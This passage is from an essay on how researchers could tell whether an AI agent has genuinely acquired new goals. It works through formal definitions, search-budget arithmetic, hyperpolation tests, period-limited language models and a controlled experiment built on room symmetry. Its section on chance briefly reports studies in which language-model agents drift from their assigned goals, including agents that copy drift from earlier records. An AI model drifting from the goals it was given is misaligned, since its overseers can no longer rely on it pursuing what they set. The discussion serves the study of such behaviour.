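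However, the grade depends on the observer's description as much as on the agent. If a quantity takes the value 0.5, that is innovation if the observer had modelled it as a whole number, but variation if the observer had allowed for fractions. An observer whose meta-model already included relations between objects would record the goal of symmetry as innovation at most. An observer who wrongly believed that the agent could only touch objects would have to revise the model when the agent first lifted one, even though it had always been able to do so.

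Banzhaf and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of model of the same software. An engineering model specifies what the programmers want the code to do, while a scientific model is built by watching the code run. The two can differ greatly. If an agent writes its tests as programs, the engineering model already covers a test for symmetry, because that test is also a program. A scientific model based on the agent's first 49 days might be unable to represent it. Taylor describes a similar mismatch in evolution, where a fixed set of possible genomes can produce transformational novelty in bodies and behaviour.

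So an observer could record a transformation that the programmer would call exploration. For goals, the programmer's classification is better supported, because a goal can belong to the space even if the agent has never pursued it. The code is therefore better evidence of what the space contains than 49 days of behaviour. Where nobody can determine the goal space from the code, a revised description shows that the agent has started doing something new, but not that it was previously unable to do it.

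### Choosing a starting point

Banzhaf and colleagues compare a change with the current description, whereas Taylor compares it with the description that observers applied at the beginning. Suppose that in the year after it first aims at symmetry, the agent acquires nine more tests for relations between objects, such as whether the chairs are evenly spaced. Banzhaf and colleagues would count one case of emergence followed by nine of innovation, because the meta-model gained the concept of a relation when symmetry appeared. Taylor would count ten transformations, because the original description had no such concept.

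Taylor's reason is that novelties of this kind open up new possibilities every time they occur, not only the first time. That is plausible for flight, since insects, birds and bats each evolved it separately and went on to new ways of life. It is less convincing for the chairs if the agent writes the test for even spacing in terms it acquired along with symmetry, because the later goal was then already in the space when the agent reached it. But if the agent acquired each of the ten tests separately, and could not have built any from the others, ten is the better count.

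An observer can compare an agent's current goals with the original description of its goal space to see how far the space has changed, and use dated revisions of that description to see whether it is still changing. If the observer kept only the latest version, even a very inventive agent would look ordinary, because each change would soon be included in the description used to judge the agent's goals.

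Espírito Santo and colleagues explain why there has to be a starting point at all. They use formal learning theory, a branch of mathematics that studies what a learner could infer from an endless supply of examples. They treat a learner, M, as a function that takes the sequence of items it has experienced so far, σ, and returns a program defining a conceptual space. A further item, a, is transformative for that learner if it changes the program:

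M(σ) ≠ M(σ followed by a)

The learner may revise its program many times before it makes anything. Espírito Santo and colleagues call this preparation if it happens before exploration starts, and transformational creativity if it happens during exploration. In real cases, the point where preparation ends and exploration begins is subjective, so they conclude that one can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only by fixing a starting point. They present this as an argument about how to apply the definition, not as a theorem.

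Researchers who report a transformed goal space without giving a starting point for the comparison have not said what changed. The choice of starting point matters a great deal for language models. Almost every goal a model can state and test is the result of a transformation if the comparison starts before the model's training, but hardly any are if it starts when an agent built on the model begins its run. For most questions about agents, the start of the run is the sensible choice, because starting earlier would credit the agent with everything its developers taught it.

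The paper's first theorem shows that experiencing something new need not transform a learner's space. One example is a learner that returns the same program whatever it experiences. The second theorem shows that a space can change when the learner experiences nothing new, using a learner whose program depends only on how many items it has seen. Both learners are deliberately unrealistic, but the second result has a realistic counterpart. An agent might see the same symmetrical room five times and form a test for symmetry only on the fifth. Researchers who looked for the cause only among its new experiences would miss it. The third theorem shows that a learner's space cannot change without new experience if the learner responds only to which items it has seen, ignoring their order and any repetition.

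One of their examples also shows a weakness in the definition. A learner might record its confidence in a note in its program and update the note after every item. Every item would then count as transformative because it changed the program's text, even if the program still picked out the same space. An agent that kept a tally of its successes beside each goal would raise the same problem. It is therefore better to compare the goals that the rules admit than the text of the rules.

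### Goals that come within reach

A goal space can stay the same size while the agent becomes able to use much more of it. Taylor notes that a fixed space may be so large that evolution could not visit all its worthwhile points in the lifetime of the universe. How much of a space matters in practice therefore depends on how much searching an agent can do, and Cao and Yang include this limit in their definition of a useful new concept.

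They use the term "vocabulary gap" for the difficulty of inventing and keeping new basic concepts, as opposed to recombining concepts that came from somewhere else. Their example is a model that has never learned any mathematics and sees scenes with five apples, seven chairs and three people. They ask whether it would form the concept of number and keep it for later use. They answer that no current system would, but they describe no experiment. Running one would mean training a capable model on data without any trace of counting, and nearly all human writing contains some.

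Under their definition, a new term is "generative" for a family of tasks and a given search budget if it meets two conditions. The first, amortised compression, requires the term to save more than it costs:

cost of the term + total length of the solutions with it < total length of the solutions without it

Solution length is the length of the shortest solution that a search can find within the budget, or infinite if the search finds none. The second condition, feasibility extension, requires that some tasks in the family that had no solution within the budget now have one. The definition also applies to goals if we take a "solution" to be a working test for a goal.

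Suppose an agent writes its tests in a language of 20 symbols and can check 10⁹ candidate strings for each goal. The shortest test for symmetry has 12 symbols. There are 20¹², or about 4.1 × 10¹⁵, strings of that length, so the agent can check only about one in four million. Now suppose it gains a term that replaces 9 of the 12 symbols. The language grows to 21 symbols, and the test shrinks to 4. There are 21⁴ = 194,481 strings of that length, so the agent can check them all and find the test. The new term therefore meets the condition on feasibility.

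The term itself costs 9 symbols to define. If every goal in the family needs a 12-symbol test that contains the same 9 symbols, the totals are:

| Goals that use the term | Symbols without it | Symbols with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| 2 | 24 | 9 + 8 = 17 |
| 3 | 36 | 9 + 12 = 21 |
| 10 | 120 | 9 + 40 = 49 |

A term for symmetry is not worth defining if the agent needs it only for the goal of making the room symmetrical. It becomes worth defining as soon as a second goal uses it, such as making the room symmetrical apart from one chair. Cao and Yang want this reuse because otherwise almost any label attached to almost any experience would count as a new concept.

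The table uses lengths calculated without the budget, although the definition requires it. With the budget, the compression condition becomes trivial whenever the feasibility condition holds and every goal in the family ends up with a test. Before the agent gains the term, the length for symmetry is infinite, so the family's total is too. Afterwards, every length is finite, so any term with a finite definition meets the condition, even one that takes a million symbols to define and serves a single goal. The obvious fix is to use the budget when checking which goals have come within reach, and to ignore it when checking whether the term saves more length than its definition adds.

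The drawback of this repair is that, as Cao and Yang point out, nobody can calculate the length of the shortest possible program in general, and limiting the search makes their measure computable. In practice, researchers would have to use the shortest tests they know of, and somebody might later find a shorter one. If someone found a 5-symbol test for symmetry in the original language, symmetry would have been within reach all along, since there are only 3.2 million strings of that length.

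New terms can also put goals out of reach. With 20 symbols, the agent can check all 64 million strings of 6 symbols. After it gains 12 more terms, there are 32⁶ such strings, or about 1.07 billion, which is slightly more than it can check. If the new terms do not shorten a 6-symbol goal, the agent may no longer find it. Researchers who look only for gains would miss this loss, so they should also run the search on goals that the agent could find before.

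The arithmetic leaves open where the term came from. To find a useful string of 9 symbols blindly, the agent would have to search 20⁹, or about 5.1 × 10¹¹, strings, which is 512 times its budget. Somebody may have taught it the term, or it may have built the term in stages. If 5 of the 9 symbols form a useful piece, the agent can find that piece among 3.2 million strings and give it a name. With that name as a 21st symbol, the whole term is only 5 symbols long, and there are about 4.1 million strings of that length. Both searches are well within the budget, but this route works only if the agent can tell that the smaller piece is worth keeping.

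The definition is harder to apply to the strongest kind of transformation, which adds a true primitive, a term that could not be written in the old language at any length. The term in this example is only an abbreviation, like DreamCoder's library functions, so the agent has changed what it can reach (T) and not what its space contains (R). Cao and Yang weigh a new term's benefit against its length in the old language. A true primitive would be infinitely long by this measure, so its benefit could never outweigh its length. Researchers would need to measure its size in some other way, for example by the number of bits it takes to store the neural network that recognises symmetry.

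This suggests that varying the budget can separate the two cases. If an agent cannot find a goal on a budget of 10⁹ but can on a budget of 10¹⁶, it only needed to search more. If no budget would be enough, the goal was not in the space. For a small language, researchers can check this by working out everything its symbols can express, as with the 60 goals in the room. For a language model, they can count the attempts it needs to propose a goal with a working test, but a long run of failures may only mean that they stopped too soon.

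The result also depends on which goals researchers include in the family. If they choose the goals after seeing what the agent does, they can easily find a family that makes the new term look worthwhile. If they choose them beforehand, they may leave out the goals that would justify the term, which is another instance of the verifier gap. Cao and Yang also allow that an agent can give an old word a new and stable meaning. Such an agent may gain a concept without adding any visible term. For example, it might keep writing "tidy" in its list of goals after its test for tidiness had become a test for symmetry.

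### A change that lasts and leads to others

Boden looked for evidence of transformation in what came afterwards, including in the evolved images of Karl Sims and William Latham. Sims's system could nest one image-generating program inside another. It showed 12 images at a time, and a person picked one or two as parents for the next set. Sims left the choice to people because he did not know which visual qualities the program should select for.

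Boden illustrated the effect of nesting with sentences. Small changes turn "The cat sat on the mat" into "The dog sat on the porch". Nesting turns it into a sentence about a cat that somebody received last Christmas from Aunt Flossie, before she went into hospital in the neighbouring town. Boden accepted that Sims's program transformed images but was less sure that it transformed styles. A style is a general pattern that an artist sustains and explores over time, and Sims's program could not sustain one because further nesting might complicate the image at any moment. People who tried to steer it towards particular colours or shapes soon found unwanted features appearing.

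Latham, who allowed only small changes, had the opposite result. He said he could not have imagined the images himself, yet they were still in his style. Boden regarded these as fairly minor transformations of fairly superficial features. She suggested that a program that allowed nesting only very rarely would be more likely to produce new styles, because there would be time to explore each one before the next major change.

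One agent might nest its goals at random. It tries to leave as many balls on the floor as there are chairs that match the first cup it lifted, then tries something equally strange and unrelated. Each goal is unlike any before it, but none leads to further goals. Another agent acquires a test for symmetry and makes the room symmetrical apart from one chair, then symmetrical in colour, then symmetrical about the table instead of the door. Boden's reasoning favours the second agent because it explored what its new test made possible.

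Compression gives a rough measure of the difference. Suppose both agents have ten new goals, each of which would have taken 12 symbols in the old language, for a total of 120. Defining a new term takes 9 symbols, and stating a goal with it takes 4. The first agent defines ten terms and uses each once, which takes 10 × (9 + 4) = 130 symbols. The second defines one term and uses it ten times, which takes 9 + (10 × 4) = 49. The second agent therefore saves 71 symbols by reusing its term, while the first uses 10 more than the old language would have needed.

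The change lasts as long as the agent keeps using the new test, even if it drops any one goal. An agent that follows learning progress may stop making the room symmetrical after a month, but the change has lasted if the agent still uses the symmetry test in other goals.

A simpler measure might be how far each new goal is from the old ones in meaning. Psychologists have tests of this kind for people. In the Divergent Association Task, a person names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A computer represents each word as a list of numbers, based on how people use it in text, and calculates the average distance between the lists. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, checked whether this and similar tests predict language models' scores on seven benchmarks, which cover creative writing, variety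 of output, combining ideas and proposing scientific research. The Divergent Association Task was the best predictor of creative writing, but none of the tests predicted performance in all four areas well.

None of them significantly predicted variety of output either. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of any model on the Divergent Association Task, but 39 of its 40 answers included the word "quasar". A simple algorithm that picks distant words one after another scored 94.1, compared with an average of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. Distance between words would also be a poor guide to goals because "lift the quasar" is far in meaning from "lift the red ball" but needs no new kind of test, only an object that the room does not contain. The agent with 60 goals had no test for "make the left side match the right", even though that goal uses only everyday words.

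A lasting family of goals is better evidence that a change was important than that it took place. In Wiggins's example, a rule change that admits a single new item is a transformation by the strict definition, but it would leave no family behind. Researchers may also stop looking too early. If a study ends the day after an agent acquires a test for symmetry, they will see only one odd goal. Boden observed that people may reject a new style at first and revive it much later, and an agent might likewise put a test aside until its circumstances make it useful.

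### Tests with an extra dimension

An agent may take a long time to transform its goals, so a test that researchers could set would be useful. The closest thing to one is a test of hyperpolation, Ord's term for generalising into a new dimension.

Suppose scientists take all their measurements along the line y = −20 and find that they fit this curve:

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

At x = 15, the value is cos 25, or about 0.99. If y is 0 at the same x, they might assume that y makes no difference and again predict 0.99. Or they might notice that 400 is 20 squared and suspect that the formula is cos(√(x² + y²)), which describes circular ripples spreading from (0, 0) and gives cos 15, or about −0.76. Ripples spreading from (0, −40) would fit the measurements equally well and give about 0.30.

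No measurement along the line can decide between these answers. Ord therefore says that hyperpolation has no single correct answer in the mathematical sense, and nor do interpolation and extrapolation. People choose between the possible answers by preferring simple functions, as with the cone of lamplight. If the scientists know that y was −20, ripples centred on (0, 0) are the simplest explanation. Ord tried the puzzle on two colleagues, and one came close, seeing a circular pattern of ridges that the line crossed off-centre. Marking such a test means judging whether an answer agrees with a particular view of which functions are simple.

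Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012), in *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, showed people examples from a space with a certain number of dimensions and asked them to predict values in a space with one more. People extended both linear and non-linear functions, although many psychological theories implied that the examples would give them too little information to do so. A statistical model could account for their answers if it started with several families of simple functions and inferred which fitted best.

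That explanation weakens the test as a sign of transformation. The statistical model starts with every function it will need, including those that use the extra dimension, and uses the examples only to select among them, which counts as exploration on the first view. A learner can therefore pass the test without changing its space of hypotheses, and people may have done so too. Ord makes a similar point about software that turns a photograph into a film, presuming that it learned mostly by interpolating and extrapolating from its training data.

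Researchers could adapt the idea to goals by looking at how an agent's tests for success extend to new cases. Suppose an agent has only moved a ball along one wall, and has learned the goal of leaving it two metres from a chair against the same wall. The researchers then let it use the whole floor, and place the ball 1.2 metres along the wall from the chair and 1.6 metres out into the room. The ball is now √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2 metres from the chair. An agent that has extended its test in the simplest way will count this as success. An agent that measures only the distance along the wall will get 1.2 metres and count it as failure. It would also count a ball 2 metres along the wall and 5 metres out as success, although that ball is nearly 5.4 metres from the chair.

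This would reveal a difference that a list of goals might not, because both agents might describe the goal as "two metres from the chair". But the agent could pass without having acquired anything new, since it might always have measured distance in two dimensions and never had occasion to show it. The result also doesn't show whether the agent would choose the goal for itself.

Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that such tests could keep up with everything people now use AI for, because designing each one requires thinking of a suitable extra dimension for the subject. They regard that as a highly creative, transformational task itself. They call the general problem of testing for transformational creativity open and possibly unsolvable. In their view, people will most likely recognise it only when agents start producing results on the scale of a new geometry or a new artistic style. Most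 people could not meet that standard, and it would miss an agent that changed its goal space modestly.

The designer's contribution is a more serious problem for goals. In the ball example, the researchers add the second dimension and the agent only has to use it. Ord suggests a harder version, in which nobody mentions a larger space. A good theorist who saw only the curve might still propose the ripples, because they explain the curve more simply. The agent would do the equivalent if it started aiming at places away from the wall while every ball it had ever moved still lay against the wall.

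## What can imitate those signs, and a test that rules it out

An agent that starts arranging its room symmetrically on day 50, and keeps doing so, shows most of the signs of a transformed goal space. But there are other possible explanations, and each needs its own check. The agent may have read about symmetrical rooms or drifted into arranging them by chance. It may be using symmetry to get something it already wanted, or symmetry may be an old goal described in new terms. The researchers may also have misjudged which goals the agent could pursue on day 1.

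### Goals the agent has read about

Graeme Ritchie introduced the "inspiring set" to compare a program's output with what went into it. The set contains every item that influenced the program's construction, such as the examples it was meant to imitate or the works its designer knew. One of Ritchie's 18 criteria is the share of outputs that lie outside the set. If an agent sets itself 200 goals and 150 of them are in its inspiring set, the share is 50/200 = 0.25. Espírito Santo and colleagues likewise define an item as novel for a learner if the learner has not experienced it.

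IMAGINE's inspiring set is easy to list because it consists of the caregiver's sentences. All 136 of its imagined sentences lay outside that set, but IMAGINE had made them by swapping words, so comparing sentences with the set can rule out copying but not recombination. A language model's inspiring set includes nearly all the text the model was trained on, and nobody can search all of that for every way of describing a symmetrical room.

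One way to avoid this problem is to change the names. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a language model with 20 billion parameters could tell which of two rival explanations reinterpreted existing concepts. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether. The model chose correctly 87 per cent of the time with the real names, but only 48 per cent of the time with replacement names, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Its accuracy on relativity stayed at 100 per cent, because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

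The paper concludes that the model behaved as though it was recalling the answers. But the researchers had made up two of the five cases, so the model could not have recalled those. Its accuracy on them fell even further, from 83 to 25 per cent, so renaming must have made the task harder in some other way too.

To test an agent's goals, researchers could describe the room as numbered shapes at coordinates, without mentioning balls, chairs or tidiness. If the agent stopped pursuing symmetry, it had probably been relying on what people write about rooms. If it kept pursuing symmetry, it might still have recognised the mirror-image pattern, as the model recognised the formula.

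### Models that stop at a date

Another way is to limit what the model reads. Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He calls this the Einstein Test, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests instead placing the system in an artificial world with hidden laws that nobody has written about.

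Several groups have trained language models on old text alone. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Both teams measured how surprising descriptions of historical events were to their models, and surprise rose for events after the cut-off. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a similar model for classical Chinese, points out that researchers should compare such a rise with a control model. Luo and colleagues used a modern model as their control, and its surprise was about the same for events from all periods.

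Some information from after a model's cut-off still gets into the model. An early version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. When Luo and colleagues asked about events after each model's cut-off, talkie's conversational version gave some correct information for 0.9 per cent of them, and their own models did so for up to 0.6 per cent. They traced two of the leaks in their own models, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications whose recorded date could be the year the series began.

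### A 1911 test for an end

In the equivalent test for an end, researchers would train a model on text up to some date, run it as an agent, and see whether it came to pursue for its own sake something that people only began to value later. General relativity suits such a test because it has a date and a set of equations, but ends rarely have either. The word "biodiversity" dates from the 1980s, for example, but people wanted to protect particular birds and forests long before that. Researchers would have to decide in advance how much of an end could already be in the old text.

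They would also have to decide what counts as success. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) counts an output as a discovery only if it exactly matches a target from after the model's knowledge cut-off. An agent that formed an end nobody had ever had would fail by that rule. The paper also found that models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. So even a result outside the inspiring set can depend on what the set contains.

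Leaks are a bigger problem for ends than for physics. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may have reached their model, and that this is hard to detect because someone has to draw out specific responses and judge them. A volume that mentions the Civil Rights Act may well contain arguments for it. Values can also enter after the model has learned from text. Levine and colleagues had a modern language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade talkie's answers during training. One version ended up talking in lists, and they accept that the grading made talkie's behaviour less true to its period.

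Removing values from a model causes a different problem, because the fewer values it starts with, the less there is to compare a new end against. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the basis for a set of physics models, was trained to follow instructions on examples that had no strong opinions, political positions or moral judgements that did not fit its period, which may help with physics.

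Levine and colleagues also built a control, a "modern twin" with talkie's architecture that was trained on recent web pages. If only the twin came to value something, the recent text would be the likely source, but if both models did, that text could not be the whole explanation. For now, a negative result would mean little, because these models are weak. When Levine and colleagues showed talkie examples of Python code, its only correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples.

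### Goals that arrive by chance

An agent may have a goal it has never read about just by luck. In *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, Ventura imagined a program called RASTER that generates random black-and-white images until one is close to a picture chosen at random from the web. RASTER has no inspiring set, so everything it produces counts as new, and it passes all three of Ritchie's criteria that Ventura considered applicable. Ventura still thought it was definitely not creative, and suggested also measuring efficiency, such as how many images a system discards for each one it keeps.

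Language model agents drift from their goals. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and measured how far their behaviour moved from a neutral baseline over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure to change course. The researchers found evidence that agents increasingly copy patterns as their context grows.

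*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested more recent agents, whose task was to maximise the profits of a simulated hedge fund. They resisted the pressure well, but often drifted when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted. This drift is copied rather than random, though an observer could mistake either kind for a new goal. Researchers can check for copying by restarting the agent without the record of its past actions.

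*An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a control for chance called a "neutral shadow model", a copy of a simulated ecology with selection switched off. Whenever populations change in the original, the shadow's populations change by the same amounts, shuffled at random among its species. A species' success is evidence of adaptation only if it exceeds what is common in the shadow.

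An agent's shadow would take up and drop goals as often as the agent does, but choose them at random. If some of the shadow's goals last 30 days, then an agent arranging its room symmetrically for a month is only weak evidence against chance. Chance is a poor explanation if the agent keeps doing so for 200 days and none of the shadow's goals lasts more than 40. The images from Karl Sims's program would probably fail this test, because no style in them lasted.

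### Old goals in new terms

Symmetry may also serve the agent's original standard, as supporters of the third view would expect. Researchers can test this by removing whatever made symmetry useful. For example, if a symmetrical room leaves a clear path for pushing chairs, they can take the chairs away. An agent that arranged the room only to clear the path should then stop, though perhaps not immediately, since it may have formed a habit.

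It is harder to tell when an agent is pursuing an old goal under a new description. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents whose goals are defined in terms of their ontology, or model of the world. Suppose an agent wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

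His solution is to translate the goal. If U gives the value of each state in the old model, and φ converts a state in the new model into probabilities over states in the old one, then:

value of a new state = the average of U over the old states that φ assigns to it

A computer searches for φ and a map in the other direction that let each model predict the other's movements and sensor readings as closely as possible.

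De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle cell almost equally between the two old inner cells. The translated goal gives the fifth cell a value of 1 and the others 0. An observer who had recorded the original goal as "stand in the fourth cell" would think the agent had acquired a new goal.

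If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give that cell a value of 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5. This could look even more like a new taste, because the agent would seem to have developed a mild liking for a cell it had not known existed.

If φ gives two new states the same probabilities over old states, the formula gives them equal values, whatever the agent used to want. A preference between them is therefore not a translation of an old goal. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, so it does not cover an agent that gains a new sensor.

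### A goal space drawn too narrowly

The researchers may have described the agent incorrectly. Perhaps they saw it touch, lift and push things and listed 60 goals, when it could have tested for symmetry from the start. Or perhaps symmetry was already in its goal space, and the agent only needed more search to find it.

To check, researchers can save a copy of the agent on day 1 and later ask the copy, without further training, to make the room symmetrical. If the copy can tell when it has succeeded, the goal was in the space from the start. For an agent with no language, they can show the copy examples of symmetrical rooms, but it may learn to recognise symmetry from those examples, so they should compare how many the day-1 copy and the day-50 agent need.

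If researchers assume that an agent can aim at anything, they will never draw its goal space too narrowly, but then no change could count as a transformation. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports an empty description that passes a reasonable test. Physicists often simplify a system by describing it with fewer variables, and one requirement is that the variables' current values predict their future values. A description that assigns zero to every state meets this requirement because zero always stays zero. It passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. Researchers detected the problem by also requiring the description to preserve measurements they had chosen beforehand. Similarly, a description of a goal space should correctly identify some goals that the agent cannot recognise.

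### Two layouts that the sixty goals cannot separate

One test in the room with 60 goals addresses most of these explanations together. The test is invented for this example and is not a published protocol. The researchers offer the agent two layouts that satisfy the same subset of those goals but differ in symmetry, and record which one it chooses.

The room contains 20 objects, one for each combination of colour and type, and 18 of them stand in mirror-image pairs of the same type. The blue ball is two metres right of the centre line, and the red ball is directly opposite, 1.5 metres left of the line. The agent may push the red ball half a metre outwards or inwards, and then the episode ends. Pushing it outwards makes the room symmetrical, apart from colour. Either way, the agent has only touched and pushed the red ball, so the same two of its 60 tests succeed and the other 58 fail.

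The two layouts also differ in the distance between the balls, which is four metres in the symmetrical layout and three in the other. To control for this, the red ball starts 2.5 metres from the line in half of the trials. In those trials, pushing it inwards makes the room symmetrical and leaves the balls closer together than pushing it outwards would. An agent that always pushes outwards, or always prefers the balls to be close together, will therefore choose symmetry in exactly half of all trials. Each half of the room contains ten objects in every layout, so an agent cannot identify the symmetrical one by counting them. Without these precautions, it would be easy to read too much into the result, as with the lists that Lenat named "Numbers".

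An agent whose ends are all among the 60 goals has no reason to prefer either layout, so in 100 trials it should choose the symmetrical one about 50 times, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. Choosing it 90 times would be (90 − 50) ÷ 5 = 8 standard deviations above the expected number. The probability of at least 90 such choices by chance is about 1.5 in 10¹⁷.

That calculation treats every trial as a separate coin toss, but an indifferent agent need not choose at random. A quirk of its neural network might break every tie in favour of the symmetrical image. The result therefore rules out luck in the individual choices but not a consistent bias. Testing separately trained agents helps with biases that arise by chance in training. If each agent were equally likely to be biased towards symmetry or away from it, the chance of ten agents all favouring symmetry would be 1 in 1,024.

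### What each control removes

The remaining explanations need further controls:

| Control | What it removes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Equalise learning progress on the two layouts | symmetry chosen because the agent is still improving at it | other rewards that the researchers do not know about |
| Put a cost on the symmetrical choice | tie-breaking and weak biases | any strong preference, whatever its origin |
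| Repeat the test later | a passing preference due to drift | a preference the agent has had all along |
| Test an untrained copy | a bias built into the network's design | everything learned in training |
| Test a copy saved on day 1 | a preference already visible before the run | a hidden preference that later experience brings out |

To equalise learning progress, the researchers let the agent practise both layouts until its success rates stop changing. An ordinary agent driven by learning progress should then go back to choosing the two equally often, while one that keeps well-practised goals on a permanent list should keep choosing symmetry.

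Each time the agent chooses symmetry, it should lose something it already values. Suppose it can still make progress at pushing the yellow chair, and each symmetrical choice takes away five attempts at that. An agent with only its old ends now has a reason to avoid symmetry, so it should choose it almost never instead of half the time. If it makes one choice in ten at random, it would choose symmetry about 5 times in 100. Choosing symmetry 60 times under these conditions would be stronger evidence of a new end than choosing it 90 times when no attempts are lost. The researchers can also measure how much the agent values symmetry by increasing the number of lost attempts until it chooses symmetry only half the time.

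A single repeat does not rule out drift. If the agent's preference drifts so much that it is equally likely to favour symmetry or asymmetry on any test day, it has an even chance of favouring symmetry again. The chance of it favouring symmetry in all of five widely spaced repeats is only 1 in 32. Between tests, the researchers should clear the record of the agent's earlier choices so that it cannot continue the pattern from that record.

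They can also look inside the network for a part that responds to symmetrical rooms, remove it, and see whether the agent goes back to choosing evenly. Finding such a part is not enough without testing its removal. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examined parts of language models that were strongly associated with particular concepts. Removing them had the expected specific effect in only 45 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 per cent for similar parts chosen as controls.

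Following the paper's main lesson, researchers should try the whole procedure on agents whose goals they already know, such as 20 limited to the 60 goals and 20 rewarded for symmetrical rooms. If many of the first group pass, or many of the second fail, the result for an agent whose goals are unknown means little.

Even an agent that passes with every control may have learned a taste for symmetry from human text. People have praised symmetrical faces, gardens and buildings for centuries, so text written before 1911 would include that praise too. An untrained copy has no such taste, so comparing the agent with it can make an old preference look new. The day-1 copy is a better comparison. If it chooses symmetry 70 times in 100 and the day-50 agent does so 90 times, the run probably strengthened an existing taste. If the day-1 copy chooses symmetry about half the time, the taste may still have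 been there but had no effect until the agent's own notes mentioned symmetry.

It would be harder to attribute the agent's preference to human text if the agent came to prefer something that people do not praise, such as a room in which no two chairs have the same number of balls within a metre. Researchers cannot decide in advance which new end an agent will acquire, but once they think it has one, they can build pairs of layouts that differ in that respect and offer them to the day-1 copy.
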